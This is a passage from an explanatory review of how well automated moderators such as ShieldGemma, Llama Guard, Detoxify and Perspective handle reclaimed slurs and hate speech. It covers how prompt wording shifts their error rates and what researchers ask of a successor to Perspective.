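The change therefore worked much like raising the threshold. It kept reclaimed posts that had scored just above 0.5 from being flagged, but made derogatory ones easier to miss. Scores fell more for reclaimed uses overall, but the results for individual slurs give little evidence that ShieldGemma distinguished the two any better. Scores for the N-word fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory uses, and scores for "bitch" fell more for derogatory uses. Even the improved F1 is below the 0.74 that a system would get by labeling every post reclaimed.

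Chance and Chang gave general models a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. It improved the labels from GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those from Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The 2024 prompting experiment had also helped only some models. The models' written reasons repeated the prompt's vocabulary whichever label they gave, so a reason that cites the definition is not evidence that the model applied it correctly.

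Chance and Chang say that Llama Guard 3 can't be steered in this way, but Hartmann and colleagues describe it as taking its policy from the prompt. The experiment didn't test Llama Guard with a rewritten policy, so it doesn't show whether one would help.

Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt can also create new errors. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which doesn't list immigration status as a protected characteristic, and Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 cases, Hy4 had caught the attack without the definition but didn't flag it with the definition, and gave the absence of immigration status from the list as its reason. The definition does list sex, but the extra misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant.

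In Yue and Vance's study, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the false rise in toxicity, as did giving it more time to reason. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved its agreement with the crowd but also increased the false rise, so a developer who chose the prompt by agreement alone would have picked one that made this error worse.

Even prompt details unrelated to the policy can change the error rate. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "don't flag", Llama 3.1's false positive rate on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%. A site that changes its moderator's prompt therefore needs to measure its error rates again, as it would after changing a threshold.

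### Sending only the difficult comments to a language model

Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms therefore tend to use language models for grey areas such as sarcasm and smaller classifiers for the rest.

If a language model sees only the comments with middling scores, the classifier's most confident mistakes remain, as they do when moderators start with the comments the classifier is least certain about. The language model can't clear a friendly post with a reclaimed slur that Detoxify scored 0.95, or catch an attack without slurs that Detoxify scored 0.1. To correct such errors, the site would also have to send the language model some comments with very high and very low scores, such as those that contain identity terms or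 slurs.

### What a successor should provide

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a replacement from Perspective's failures:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model, data and metric behind every result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Context | Information about the speaker, the target and the preceding conversation |
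| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Languages | Separate tests and results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source code, and separation from the systems the tool evaluates |
| Transparency | Outside access to the weights, training data and annotation instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition developed with affected communities that preserves their disagreements |
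| Accountability | Regular published audits, with a record of what changed in response |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that no single one can end the service |

They conclude that no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's concept of toxicity and covers fewer languages than Perspective. OpenAI's endpoint has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". Guard models let users supply their own definition of toxicity, but users track prompt versions no better than developers tracked model versions.

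This assessment is based on documentation, since Hartmann and colleagues did not test the systems. Results from Detoxify are still easier to reproduce than those from a hosted service, because researchers can keep the same weights. Guard models share that advantage if researchers also save the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use open models with clear versions until a proper successor exists.

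Guard models are credited with progress on context, but a written policy only defines what counts as a violation. Interpreting a reclaimed slur also requires knowing who is speaking. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about speakers would put more personal data about vulnerable people at risk.

### The archive of Perspective scores

Hartmann and colleagues' archive lists Perspective's scores, query details and identifiers for 5.9 million texts, but not the texts. Users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

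The archive can't score new comments, so it can't replace a moderation tool. But a researcher could run Detoxify on an archived dataset, find the texts where the two tools disagree, and check whether harmless mentions of a group are more common among Detoxify's flags or Perspective's.

That check needs human labels. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to use Perspective's archived scores only for historical comparison, and to base new evaluations on human labels where possible. Treating the archived scores as correct would again give a replacement a higher score for repeating Perspective's mistakes.
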